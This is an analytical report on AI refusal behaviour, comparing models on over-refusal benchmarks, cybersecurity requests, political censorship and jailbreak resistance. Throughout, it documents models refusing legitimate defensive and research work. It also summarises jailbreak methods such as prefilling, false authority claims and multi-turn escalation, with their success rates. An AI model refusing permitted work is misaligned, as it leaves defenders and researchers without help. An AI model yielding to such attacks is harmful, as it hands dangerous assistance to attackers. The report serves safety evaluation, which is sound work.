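*J* is 1 for a model that refuses every dual-use prompt and no harmless ones, and 0 for a model that refuses both at the same rate. Kimi K2.6 ranks first of the 19 models by overall refusal rate but thirteenth by *J*, because it refused almost everything. Grok 4.20 ranks seventh by refusal rate and first by *J*. Refusals of harmless prompts more than doubled between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7. Opus 4.5 already refused every dual-use prompt, so the extra caution brought no benefit on this test.

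A weakness of *J* is that every answer to a dual-use prompt counts as a mistake, even though the researchers deliberately gave these prompts a legitimate research context. One asks for a protein that binds tightly to a bacterial toxin, which could be a first step towards an antidote. If *J* is calculated with the 15 openly harmful prompts instead, the ranking changes a lot. Grok 4.20 still leads with 0.970, but Gemini 3.1 Pro rises to 0.922 and the open-weight Nemotron 3 Super to 0.889. Both are then ahead of all four Claude models, which GLM-5 also passes with 0.729. This set of prompts is small, but it is a better measure of whether a model can tell research from an attempt to cause harm.

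Partial answers make both versions harder to interpret. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave partial answers to 64.3% of the dual-use prompts, and all of them count as failures to refuse in *J*. Weidener and colleagues did not grade how much help these answers contained, so some may have withheld just the dangerous part, while others may have been full protocols with a disclaimer.

### Harmless cybersecurity requests

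Over-refusal has already hampered the response to an emergency. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Saebo and colleagues report that leading models refused to help Hugging Face with critical defensive work, so the company switched to open-weight models that it hosted itself.

The CyberDualEval benchmark includes both safe and risky security requests. Requests to find and explain a flaw count as safe, and requests for a working exploit count as risky. A proof of concept could be either, so three security experts rated each one from 1 to 4 by how close it would bring an attacker to a usable weapon. Ratings of 1 and 2 count as safe, which gives the benchmark 587 safe requests and 703 risky ones. When two experts rated the same proof of concept, they disagreed on whether it was safe about 18% of the time.

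Safe utility is the share of safe requests that a model completes successfully, and the threat score is the same share for risky requests. Saebo and colleagues calculated both on 401 requests whose results they could check automatically. A refusal counts as a failure in both scores, so each depends on both willingness and skill. The three open-weight models had the highest safe utility, at 61.9% to 68.2%, and the highest threat scores, at 59% to 64%. Five of the seven closed models had a threat score of zero because their services allowed no proofs of concept or exploits.

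These five services differed widely in how often they complied with safe requests. GPT-6 Astra complied with 72.4% and Claude Opus 5.5 with only 37.6%. Since Opus 5.5 refused every request for a proof of concept, its compliance rate implies that it also refused about half of the requests only to find and explain a flaw.

The 37.6% refusal rate may overstate how often users are refused. When Anthropic's cyber filter stops Opus 5.5, the service can pass the request to the older Claude Opus 5. The test stopped at that point and recorded a refusal, even if Opus 5 would have answered. Nearly all of Opus 5.5's refusals were of this kind, consistent with the closed models overall, where 99.5% of refusals came from filters or fallbacks.

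The open-weight lead in safe utility also depends on what counts as safe. If only proofs of concept rated 1 count, Opus 5.5 reaches 66.2% and overtakes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 63.1%. Opus 5.5 succeeded on 78.1% of the safe requests it accepted, which partly offsets its refusals.

A third score, refusal quality, does not measure skill. Like *J*, it is the share of safe requests answered plus the share of risky requests refused, minus 1. GLM-5.3 refused nothing, so it scored 0 despite its high safe utility. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, 0.724, but a crude rule of explaining every flaw and refusing everything else would score 0.733.

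Explaining a legitimate purpose doesn't reliably help users. Saebo and colleagues added an introduction to requests in a subset of 50 tasks, such as a statement that the user worked on the software's security team. Opus 5.5 complied with 53.4% of the safe requests without an introduction and between 37.0% and 50.7% with one. *RefusalBench* found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 61.7% of a small set of harmless prompts when the system prompt described the user as a credentialed researcher, up from 41.7%.

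### One trade-off curve or several

In CyberDualEval, the open-weight models were more helpful largely because they were less safe. They almost never refused, which raised both their safe utility and threat scores.

Making a single model refuse more harmful prompts usually makes it refuse more harmless ones too. When Cui and colleagues added a system prompt asking for safe and helpful answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusal rate rose by about 35 percentage points on harmful prompts and 55 on harmless ones. Mistral Large's rose by about 20 points on harmful prompts and only 10 on harmless ones.

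Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the same trade-off during training. During reinforcement learning, a specialised safety version of the open-weight Beam model improved its refusal of harmful requests by 8.3% in relative terms, while its compliance with harmless requests fell by 10.5%. Merging several specialised versions into one model later reversed much of both changes.

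However, models do not all make the same tradeoff between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. *OR-Bench* found a correlation of 0.89 between refusals of harmful and harmless prompts, which suggests that they nearly do, but a model that tends to refuse any request scores high on both measures. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff*, which tested 21 open-weight models with the same prompts, counted a response to a harmful prompt as unsafe only if its content was harmful. A model could therefore do well by answering harmlessly, for instance by correcting a hateful premise. Measured this way, over-refusal and harmful compliance had a correlation of −0.03, effectively zero.

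This figure understates the link between refusing harmless prompts and complying with harmful ones, because one model, the Indian Airavata, refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and still produced harmful content for 11.7% of harmful ones. Without Airavata, the paper's published rates give a correlation of about −0.38, a moderate trade-off with many exceptions. The harmful-compliance rates are also less certain than the over-refusal rates, because the audit's two AI judges agreed much less about harm (a correlation of 0.36) than about over-refusal (0.99).

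Some models nonetheless do worse than others on both over-refusal and harmful compliance. Llama 3 8B had a harmful compliance rate of 0.30% and an over-refusal rate of 11.1% on the OR-Bench prompts. Qwen 2.5 7B, an open-weight model of similar size, had a lower over-refusal rate (0.80%) and a harmful compliance rate that was no higher (0.16%). In *RefusalBench*, GPT-5.5 refused more harmless prompts than Claude Opus 4.5 and fewer dual-use ones. In CyberDualEval, Opus 5.5 refused far more safe requests than GPT-6 Astra but no more of the risky ones.

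Greater capability may improve the trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. In early versions of Beam's safety training, Reflection AI enlarged the model from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters and kept the data and method the same. Over-refusal fell by 48.7% in relative terms, while performance on harmful requests got only 3.1% worse. On the company's own test, the finished Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones.

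Open-weight models therefore refuse few harmless requests for different reasons. DeepSeek V3.2 answered every harmless prompt in *RefusalBench*, but it also answered nearly all of the openly harmful ones, so it was helpful only because it rarely refused anything in the benchmark. Nemotron 3 Super was almost as helpful on the harmless prompts but refused 89.3% of the openly harmful ones.

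## Permissive policy or failed safety training

A model may answer a kind of harmful request because its developer chose to allow it (permissive policy), tried and failed to train the model to refuse it (failed training), or never considered it (neglect). All three produce the same low refusal rate, but only failed training is direct evidence about how well safety post-training works.

### Telling the explanations apart

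Testers can look at what the developer has published, whether the model's behaviour changes when they reword a request, and how much an attack raises the compliance rate.

| | Published intentions | Same request, reworded | Plain and attacked requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive policy | Model may answer | Model answers every version | Little difference, because there are few refusals to break |
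| Failed training | Model should refuse | Model refuses some versions and answers others | Often a large difference |
| Neglect | No mention of the request | Model answers most versions, with a few accidental refusals | Little difference |

Permissive policy and neglect produce almost the same test results, so only a document or statement from the developer can distinguish them. Safety training that partly failed is easy to recognise, as when a model refuses plain requests but complies under attack. If the training failed completely, the model answers everything, and again only a document would show that the developer intended it to refuse some requests.

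Both behavioural tests can give misleading results. The rewording has to leave the meaning unchanged, because a sensible policy can allow a question from a student and refuse the same question from someone who says they plan to hurt people. Testers should also measure the effect of an attack as a share of the requests that the model first refused. A model that refuses only five of 100 plain requests can't show a gap of more than five percentage points, even if the attack overcomes every refusal.

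DeepSeek V3.2 refused 1.3% of the openly harmful biology prompts in *RefusalBench*. A rate that low makes it unlikely that safety training on such prompts partly succeeded, but the model's behaviour alone does not show whether its developer chose a permissive policy, neglected safety training, or tried it and failed outright.

### What developers have published

Few developers have published enough to show whether a model is permissive by policy or because its safety training failed. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) examines whether developers have published behaviour specifications (detailed documents on how a model should act) and whether they have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its evidence runs to 3 June 2026.

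| Developer | Model examined | Detailed specification | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude's constitution | Signed |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | Model Spec | Signed |
| Meta | Muse Spark | Promised | Declined |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | None available | Signed |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 | None available | Signed safety chapter only |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 | None available | Signed |
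| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3.2 | None available | No public stance |
| Z.ai | GLM-5 | None available | No public stance |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.5 | None available | No public stance |

The index did not cover Moonshot AI. "None available" doesn't mean that a company has no policy, since the researchers excluded internal training documents and brief general descriptions. Mistral and xAI have agreed to write down some of their intentions under the safety chapter of the EU code, which calls for signatories to list the topics on which a model should refuse instructions. That list goes into a report for regulators, and the public may never see it.

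OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The document is about 28,000 words long, according to the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI uses it to guide human raters, trains its reasoning models to consult it before they answer, and publishes test prompts for checking whether models follow it. The Spec gives OpenAI's fundamental rules the highest priority, followed by system-level rules, instructions from developers who build on the model, and instructions from users. Some intended refusals therefore depend on what the business deploying the model has told it, and a tester who sends requests without such instructions sees only the default behaviour.

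OpenAI's Model Spec permits some answers that a refusal benchmark might wrongly count as harmful compliance. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, summarises an early 2025 version that classed hazardous information as "restricted" content. The model was not supposed to produce such information but could translate or otherwise transform text that the user supplied.

Claude's constitution is less useful for this purpose. Anthropic rewrote it in January 2026 to favour good values and judgement over strict rules, so it may not specify whether Claude should refuse a particular borderline request.

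Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes DeepSeek as saying that it filters hate speech, pornography and violence out of its training data. The company evidently thought about those harms, but a rule for filtering training data doesn't specify which requests the model should refuse.

Reflection AI has defined its safety policy more precisely than most open-weight developers. For its Beam model, it lists 15 categories of harm, with examples of forbidden content in each, and divides requests into four levels: clearly harmless, sensitive but permissible, harmful with an ambiguous or innocent-looking purpose, and clearly harmful. To train refusals, Reflection gave a model the written policy and had it reason through several answers to each request. A judge model discarded the answers that broke the policy. Another model then rewrote the remaining reasoning so that it no longer recited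 the policy, and Beam's safety version learned from the result without seeing the policy.

Because these intentions are public, Beam's lapses are fairly easy to interpret. Beam fails to refuse or redirect 11.1% of the harmful requests in Reflection's own test. These are failures of training, since the company wanted refusals. The figure overstates how much harmful help Beam gives, because the test counts any answer to a harmful request as a failure, even one that withholds the dangerous details. About half of the test conversations are adversarial, and the 11.1% combines them with direct requests, so it doesn't show how much of the failure is due to attacks.

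### Cyber refusals that follow wording

In cybersecurity, a permissive policy is especially hard to distinguish from failed safety training, because attackers and defenders ask for many of the same things. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) uses 2,390 conversations from a sanctioned cyber defense competition, so every request was legitimate. The models refused 12.2% of requests overall. A safety-focused model refused 19.5%, a frontier model 10.2% and an open-source model 6.6%.

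Wording had a large effect on refusals. The models refused 30.5% of prompts that contained terms such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of prompts that lacked them but that the researchers considered equivalent in meaning. These refusals seem to depend on vocabulary and little on how harmful the request was. This effect accounts for only a small part of the problem, though. If these two groups make up the whole sample, the overall rate implies that only about one prompt in twenty contained such terms, and that those prompts produced about 13% of the refusals.

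Scale Labs found that claims of authorisation made refusals more common. When it rewrote prompts to remove such claims, such as that the user was on the defending team, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%.

A model that decides what to refuse by wording will refuse some defenders who use attackers' terms and help some attackers who avoid them. GLM-5.2 refuses most overtly malicious cyber questions but never refused CAISI's agentic exploit tasks. Z.ai may have meant to allow those tasks as legitimate security work. It may instead have trained the model to refuse alarming chat messages, and that training did not carry over to blandly worded tasks. Or it may never have considered agents at all, which is quite plausible because the whole field has paid little attention to when agents should refuse. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* points out that existing benchmarks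 neglect this question and mainly measure how well agents complete offensive tasks.

Even a careful developer has no obviously correct rule for which cybersecurity requests a model should refuse. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) describes each request by five properties: how much it contributes to an attack, how risky that attack is, how technically complex the request is, how much it helps defenders, and how often legitimate users make such requests. Developers can weigh these properties differently and reach different decisions about the same request. The security-testing company Irregular warns in *Same Request, Different Outcome* that a highly restrictive policy would probably block many useful defensive requests.

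### Kimi K2 Thinking and the argument from censorship

Censorship is another way to investigate what a developer could have done. In late 2025, CAISI asked Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking politically sensitive questions in four languages and measured what share of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points its answers agreed with. The average was about 26% in Chinese, similar to DeepSeek R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. It was 7% in English and minimal in Spanish and Arabic.

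CAISI's published results for this model include no test of harmful requests, but a later model, Kimi K2.5, answered about 86% of SecureBio's dangerous biology prompts. Together, these findings suggest an argument that Moonshot's low refusal rates are a choice:

1. Kimi models withhold or slant answers on politically sensitive topics.
2. Moonshot caused this by training the models.
3. The same methods would work for dangerous biology and cyber requests.
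4. Moonshot knew about such requests and could afford to train refusals of them.
5. So Moonshot chose to let its models answer.

Premise 1 is true, but CAISI's score is weak evidence of trained refusal. The score measures agreement with official narratives, which a model could learn from state media in its Chinese training data without Moonshot intending it. That would also help explain why the score is so much higher in Chinese.

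*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. The researchers asked four Chinese models, including Kimi K2.6, for help with lawful and peaceful political activities, and changed only the cities and the word for the government. In English, the models refused 86.1% of the requests set in China, 24.0% of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5% of those set in an invented place. Kimi, for example, drew up a plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but directed the user to official channels when the cities were Chinese. Four American models showed a weaker version of the pattern, refusing 22.9% of the requests set in China and none of those set in a foreign democracy, so Chinese censorship rules may not explain the whole difference.

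Premise 2 is less secure because a provider's filters can also block political content. Liu and colleagues could not separate filters from learned refusals. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reports that Kimi K2.6, when accessed through Moonshot's own service, refused 20 questions about company reports. Eight were about the liquor company Kweichow Moutai, and mentions of Chinese political leaders triggered those refusals. Six were about Nintendo, whose report contained nothing politically sensitive. The paper attributes the refusals to content filters and warns that reaching a model through an intermediary can hide its vendor's filter. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues suggest in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* that trained refusal may be too unreliable for strict information control, which would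 give providers a reason to use filters.

Some of the censorship seems to be in the weights. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* reports that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the embedded political guidance. But the censorship does not always carry over to distilled models. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a DeepSeek model that denied there was evidence of Uyghur detention camps, and a model distilled from it that acknowledged the detentions.

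Premise 3 is the weakest, because political refusals can be crude and still serve their purpose. Names and places often identify a political topic, whereas a malicious request for an exploit can look like ordinary security work. The Chinese models that Liu and colleagues tested refused 42% of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone. But when asked to classify such criticism, three of the four recognised it as non-mobilising 95.2% of the time. A developer may accept this much over-refusal in politics, but it would lose programmers as customers if its model refused every mention of exploits.

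The political refusals are also fragile. In preliminary results, an automated search found rewordings that got the Chinese models to answer 74.5% of the requests they had first refused in English. These refusals therefore do not show that the developers could train robust refusals of any kind.

A weaker version of premise 3 still holds, which is that Moonshot could very probably have trained its models to refuse plain harmful requests more often than they do. A plain request for help with a biological weapon is at least as easy to recognise as a request for help with a petition, and teaching a model to refuse it need not take much data. Safety examples made up 1.6% of the data that Reflection AI used to fine-tune Beam's safety version, and safety tasks made up 5% of its reinforcement learning mixture. The work was greater than these shares suggest, because Reflection needed repeated rounds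 of attacks to find useful examples.

Premise 4 and the question of motive remain. Chinese AI services must register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before public launch, and their developers must maintain a keyword library of at least 10,000 entries, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered. Political restrictions are therefore a condition of doing business in China. A company that works hard to meet legal requirements and does little else has set its priorities, but it may never have decided that its model should answer dangerous biology questions. The argument makes inability an unlikely explanation for Moonshot's low refusal rate on plain requests, but it can't distinguish a permissive policy from neglect.

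The argument is even harder to extend to Chinese developers in general. Liu and colleagues compared 58 political requests with 58 other harmful requests of similar severity. The refusal gap between Chinese and American models was 18.4 points larger on the political requests, but randomly shuffling the eight models' national labels produces a difference at least that large 24% of the time. Without GPT-4o and Gemini, the difference falls to −0.9 points. Weidener and colleagues likewise found that a developer's home jurisdiction did not predict refusal of biology research prompts.

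Censorship can make a model look safer. In *InfoOps Bench* (2026), a test of whether models help with information operations, Chinese models complied less than most Western ones. The paper attributes part of the low compliance of two Chinese companies' models to political censorship, because those models also refused requests involving criticism of China that appears in mainstream reporting.

### The case for permissive defaults and the problem of recall

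A deliberate choice to allow dual-use requests could be legitimate. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* argues that each refusal forces a security analyst to do the work by hand, while attackers face no such obstacle. Cisco has a stake in this argument because it sells security products, but the 12.2% refusal rate in *Defensive Refusal Bias* shows that the problem is real.

The developer of an open-weight model also knows very little about who will use it. A school and a security firm need different limits, and each can add its own filters. Someone set on misuse can remove the model's learned refusals, so making them strict mostly inconveniences honest users.

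Reflection AI argues more broadly that open-weight models let outside researchers inspect them, find their weaknesses and make them safer, and that openness brings the benefits of AI to more people. The company judges its releases by marginal risk, meaning the risk a new model adds to what is already available.

The main objection is that nobody can recall published weights. Google apparently tightened Gemini 3.1 Pro's biology safeguards within weeks by adding a filter. An open-weight developer can do the same on its own service and can publish a stricter version, but copies already released keep the permissive default, even if the model turns out to be more dangerous than anyone expected.

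Each release also becomes part of the baseline for measuring the next one's marginal risk, so a series of releases could greatly increase risk even if every developer correctly judged its own contribution to be small.

Refusals may still be useful even though people can remove them. Liu and colleagues draw on research into internet censorship, which found that restrictions deter many people even when determined users can get around them. Learned refusals could likewise stop people who lack the skill or patience to modify a model, or who use it through someone else's service.

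Permissive defaults are easiest to justify for dual-use cyber requests, because defenders need much of the same help as attackers. They are much harder to justify for requests that state a malicious purpose, because refusing those harms few legitimate users. Developers can separate the two kinds of request to a useful degree. In *RefusalBench*, for example, the open-weight Nemotron 3 Super refused most of the openly harmful biology prompts and almost none of the harmless ones.

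## Resistance to jailbreaks

In January 2025, researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried to jailbreak the newly released open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with 50 harmful prompts, and it answered all 50. With so few prompts, the true success rate could have been as low as 94%, which would still be high. A bigger limitation is that the 100% figure doesn't measure how hard the jailbreak was to find. A model that an amateur can break in ten minutes and one that takes experts a week could both score 100%.

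Testers therefore also use two measures of attacker effort. Both involve searching for a universal jailbreak, because someone planning an attack needs answers to many questions and gains little from a single success.

| Measure | What testers report | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate of fixed attacks | Share of harmful requests that a model answers under a set list of attacks | Attacks that are not on the list, and the effort it took to find those that are |
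| Expert time | Hours a skilled team needs to find a universal jailbreak | How far the result depends on the team's skill, prior knowledge and luck |
| Search cost | Money an attacker needs to find a universal jailbreak by trying many attacks | Attacks outside the set, and the cost of building the tools |

### Single messages and conversations

In a larger Cisco study later in 2025, *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues sent 1,024 single-message attacks to each of eight open-weight models. They then had another AI model hold conversations with each target, usually of five to ten turns. In each conversation, the attacking model pursued one of 96 harmful goals and adapted to the target's replies, using five broad strategies such as role-play and gradual escalation. The paper reports 499 conversations, probably per model, since 96 goals times five strategies makes 480.

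| Model | Success rate, single message | Success rate, conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.0% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.7% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 12.7% | 86.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18.1% | 79.7% |
| Phi-4 | 6.4% | 54.2% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.4% | 48.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 6.4% | 39.7% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 15.3% | 25.9% |

The average success rate rose from 13.1% for single messages to 64.2% for conversations. The paper describes the increase as twofold to tenfold, but its figures range from 1.7-fold for Gemma to 8.5-fold for Phi-4. Conversation length may not explain the whole increase, because the two tests used different sets of harmful goals, and an attacker who can adapt over several turns gets something close to several tries.

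Gemma 3 1B resisted single-message jailbreaks less well than four of the other models, but it resisted jailbreaks spread over a conversation better than all of them. Cisco credits Google's emphasis on safety training. However, this Gemma model has one billion parameters, far fewer than the others, and may have failed to produce harmful content because it lost track of long conversations. Testing a larger Gemma model in the same way would help distinguish these explanations.

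Chang and colleagues also link the largest gaps to developers' priorities. Meta has told developers that they control how safety is tailored, and Mistral acknowledged that Large 2 had no moderation mechanisms. If both companies expected their customers to add protection, the high attack success rates partly reflect a choice about who should provide it. This explanation is plausible, but eight models are too few to establish it.

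GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old and fairly weak model, served as both attacker and judge in the conversations. The paper warns of false positives and negatives without estimating how common they are. Cisco also has a commercial interest in the result, because it ran the tests with its own security product and the paper urges organisations to adopt such products. The study included no closed models, so it can't show that open-weight models are easier to jailbreak.

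### Broad refusals that collapse under attack

A model can refuse nearly every plain request and still have low resistance to jailbreaks. In *Security Stress Test*, FAR.AI researchers Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro refused every direct request for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks or terrorism. They then tried three kinds of attack on the model, which succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain.

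| Kind of attack | Attacker's effort | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak, reused without changes | 15 minutes | 100% |
| False claim of authority | 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| Prefilling, in which the attacker writes the start of the model's reply | 150 minutes | 99.6% |

The first jailbreak had been posted on social media for the previous model, DeepSeek V3.2, and it still worked on the newer one. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so its answers were not the "empty" kind that StrongREJECT identified. FAR.AI's write-up omits the number of requests and the method of judging the answers, so the difference between 98% and 100% means little. The weakest attack in *DARWIN* was much less successful against the same model.

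V4 Pro's refusals collapsed under attack, which is a clear failure of safety training because DeepSeek evidently wanted the model to refuse these requests. Publishing the weights can't explain the failure, since FAR.AI attacked the model through DeepSeek's own service, where the company could have added a filter against a jailbreak that was already public.

Moonshot AI's newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, shows the same pattern. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) report that it complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% when they prefilled its reply with the same short text every time. The second figure is the highest they report, so the average may be lower.

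The 0.3% is far below the rate for the earlier Kimi K2.5, which answered about 86% of SecureBio's dangerous biology prompts. The requests were different, but a drop this large suggests that Moonshot has since put substantial effort into refusals, and that it could have done so earlier.

Closed models have an advantage against prefilling attacks that does not come from training. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can write the opening of its reply, but the provider of a closed model can decline to offer that feature. A closed model that did badly under prefilling in a laboratory could therefore still be safe from it in practice.

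According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot reduced K3.1 Pro's offensive cyber capabilities. If the reduction worked, a compliance score would overstate the danger, because a jailbreak can make a model comply with a request for an exploit but cannot give it the skill to write one. Once people have the weights, though, they might be able to restore that skill with further training.

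### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which evaluates frontier models for the British government, has measured resistance by how long its own experts take to jailbreak a model. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of its team, compared two closed models released six months apart. The team jailbroke the older model in about 10 minutes with a public attack it already knew. The newer one took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long.

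This is a big improvement, but search times depend a lot on luck. Suppose that each time comes from one search and that a breakthrough is equally likely at every moment. For two equally secure models, the chance that the newer one takes at least *r* times as long is then

1 / (1 + *r*).

With *r* = 42, the chance is about 2.3%, so the newer model was probably harder to break, though the true ratio could be far from 40. The measure also depends on what the attackers know, so part of the rise may come from one familiar attack no longer working. But Davies says the team's methods become more sophisticated whenever defences improve, so the newer model may have faced better attackers.

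The time needed to jailbreak a model can vary with the type of request. One model took about five hours to break on a narrow set of biological misuse requests but about 10 minutes on other harmful requests. Among the latest models from different providers, times ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. Davies attributes the differences to targeted investment in extra training and in classifiers that flag harmful interactions. The team had still jailbroken every model it had tried.

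More capable models were only slightly more resistant to attack in a competition that UK AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan, in which people attacked models in many situations. Davies plotted the models' resistance against their scores on GPQA, a difficult science test. The summary published with the talk gives an *R*² of 0.097, so differences in GPQA score account for less than 10% of the variation in resistance. If that holds more widely, the modest capability lead of closed models explains little of any advantage they have in resisting jailbreaks.

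The same summary states that open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. This figure does not appear in the transcript, where Davies says only that UK AISI has seen "much, much less progress" when attackers can manipulate the weights directly and remove the safeguards. The number may come from a slide, but it is of little use without knowing which models, domain and method it is based on. It may not concern jailbreaks in the usual sense, because changing a model's weights is a different attack from rewording its input.

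### The price of a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) measures effort in dollars. Its first edition, in July 2026, tested four closed models: Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers randomly combined 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources, into 1,000 attacks. An experienced red-teamer, who attacks systems to find their weaknesses, put together another 500 by hand.

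The attacks were tested on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Testing every attack on every request and model would have cost too much, so each attack had to qualify in stages, separately for each model and domain. It had to work on at least half of 8 requests, then on at least half of 24 new ones, and finally on at least 75% of all 72. Attacks that passed the last stage counted as universal.

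| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The expert's attacks were far more likely than random ones to be universal against the two weaker models. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal, compared with about 6% of the random ones. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and about 2%. The prices therefore apply to an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools but little skill, and a skilled attacker would pay less.

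The cost also depends on how one defines it. The average in the table is FAR.AI's spending on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. For Grok's cyber domain alone, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost at $24. The technical report also estimates what an attacker would spend to find just one jailbreak and confirm that it works reliably:

cost ≈ price per query × attacks tried before one works × queries per attack.

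This method adjusts for near-identical jailbreaks, since one of ten versions of the same idea is harder to find by chance than one of ten separate ideas. It estimates the cost for Grok's cyber domain at $206, more than eight times as much. The model ranking stayed the same under every setting FAR.AI tried, so it is more trustworthy than the dollar figures.

### What zero successes can establish

FAR.AI cannot calculate an average cost for a model that no attack broke. Instead it calculates the lowest cost that would be consistent with the failures. If a share *q* of all possible attacks were universal, the chance that *n* random attacks would all fail to be universal is

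(1 − *q*)^*n*.

This chance falls to 5% when *q* is about 3/*n*, a shortcut known as the rule of three. After 1,000 failures, *q* is therefore unlikely to be above 0.3%, and an attacker would need to try at least 333 attacks on average to find a universal one. Multiplying this minimum by the cost of testing each attack gives a lower bound on the price of finding one, which FAR.AI puts at $14,200.

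The upper bound on the success rate is the same for every combination of model and domain in which no jailbreak attempt succeeded. It reflects the number of attempts, so it cannot show whether Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to jailbreak. With 10,000 failed attempts, the bound would have been about ten times as high for the same models.

The bound also applies only to the kinds of attack in FAR.AI's set. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that learn from the target's responses, which are often more powerful. UK AISI had broken every model it had tried by December 2025, which is a good reason to doubt that either of the two stronger models is unbreakable.

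The 75% threshold is also stricter than it looks. An attack counted as successful only if three automated graders agreed that the answer was compliant, relevant and detailed enough. Compared with human labels on 600 responses, the graders counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successful and missed 23.6% of successful ones. At these error rates, an attack with a true success rate of 90% would score only about 69%, below the threshold.

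The graders missed a third of the successes in biology, so even an attack that always worked might score only 67%. The real effect is probably smaller, because some attacks passed in explosives even though the graders missed 27% of successes there. The missed successes may mostly be borderline answers. Still, FAR.AI probably undercounted universal jailbreaks, especially in biology.

### Filters and the leaderboard results

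Even the two weaker models resisted every random attack in biology. The table shows the estimated cost of finding one reliable jailbreak in each domain and the share of plain harmful requests that the provider's service blocked before the model could respond. The blocked shares are averages over the leaderboard's two sets of requests.

| Domain | Grok 4.5: cost | Grok 4.5: blocked | Gemini 3.1 Pro: cost | Gemini 3.1 Pro: blocked |
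|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | 39% | $307 | 1% |
| Biological | More than $14,200 | 82% | More than $14,200 | 99% |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | 6% | $393 | 0% |
| Explosives | $164 | 0% | $316 | 0% |
| Cyber | $206 | 0% | $581 | 0% |

xAI's and Google's services blocked most plain requests only in biology, which was also the only domain where random search found no universal jailbreak for their models. Filters are the most likely reason it found none, although the graders' errors in biology may have contributed. A partial filter did not help much in chemistry. xAI blocked 39% of plain chemical requests, but by this estimate chemistry was still the cheapest domain in which to jailbreak Grok.

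Anthropic's service blocked every plain request to Claude Fable 5 in all five domains. The model's perfect result is therefore evidence about Anthropic's whole system, but it provides very little evidence about how well the company trained the model to refuse.

OpenAI's service blocked only about 1% of plain chemical requests and 8% of explosives requests to GPT-5.6 Sol before the model began to answer, but no jailbreak was universal in either domain. Good safety training could explain this, as could monitors that stop an answer after the model has begun to write it. The figures for blocked requests probably leave out answers stopped this way.

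The older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also yielded no universal jailbreaks. The expert found ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but the newer Grok was about as vulnerable or more so in the other four domains. xAI seems to have strengthened its safeguards in biology and left the other domains largely alone, much as UK AISI found in its tests of biological misuse.

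### Open-weight models on the same scale

All four models in the first edition of the leaderboard are closed, yet the cost of jailbreaking them varies at least 240-fold, so keeping a model's weights private is not enough to make it hard to jailbreak.

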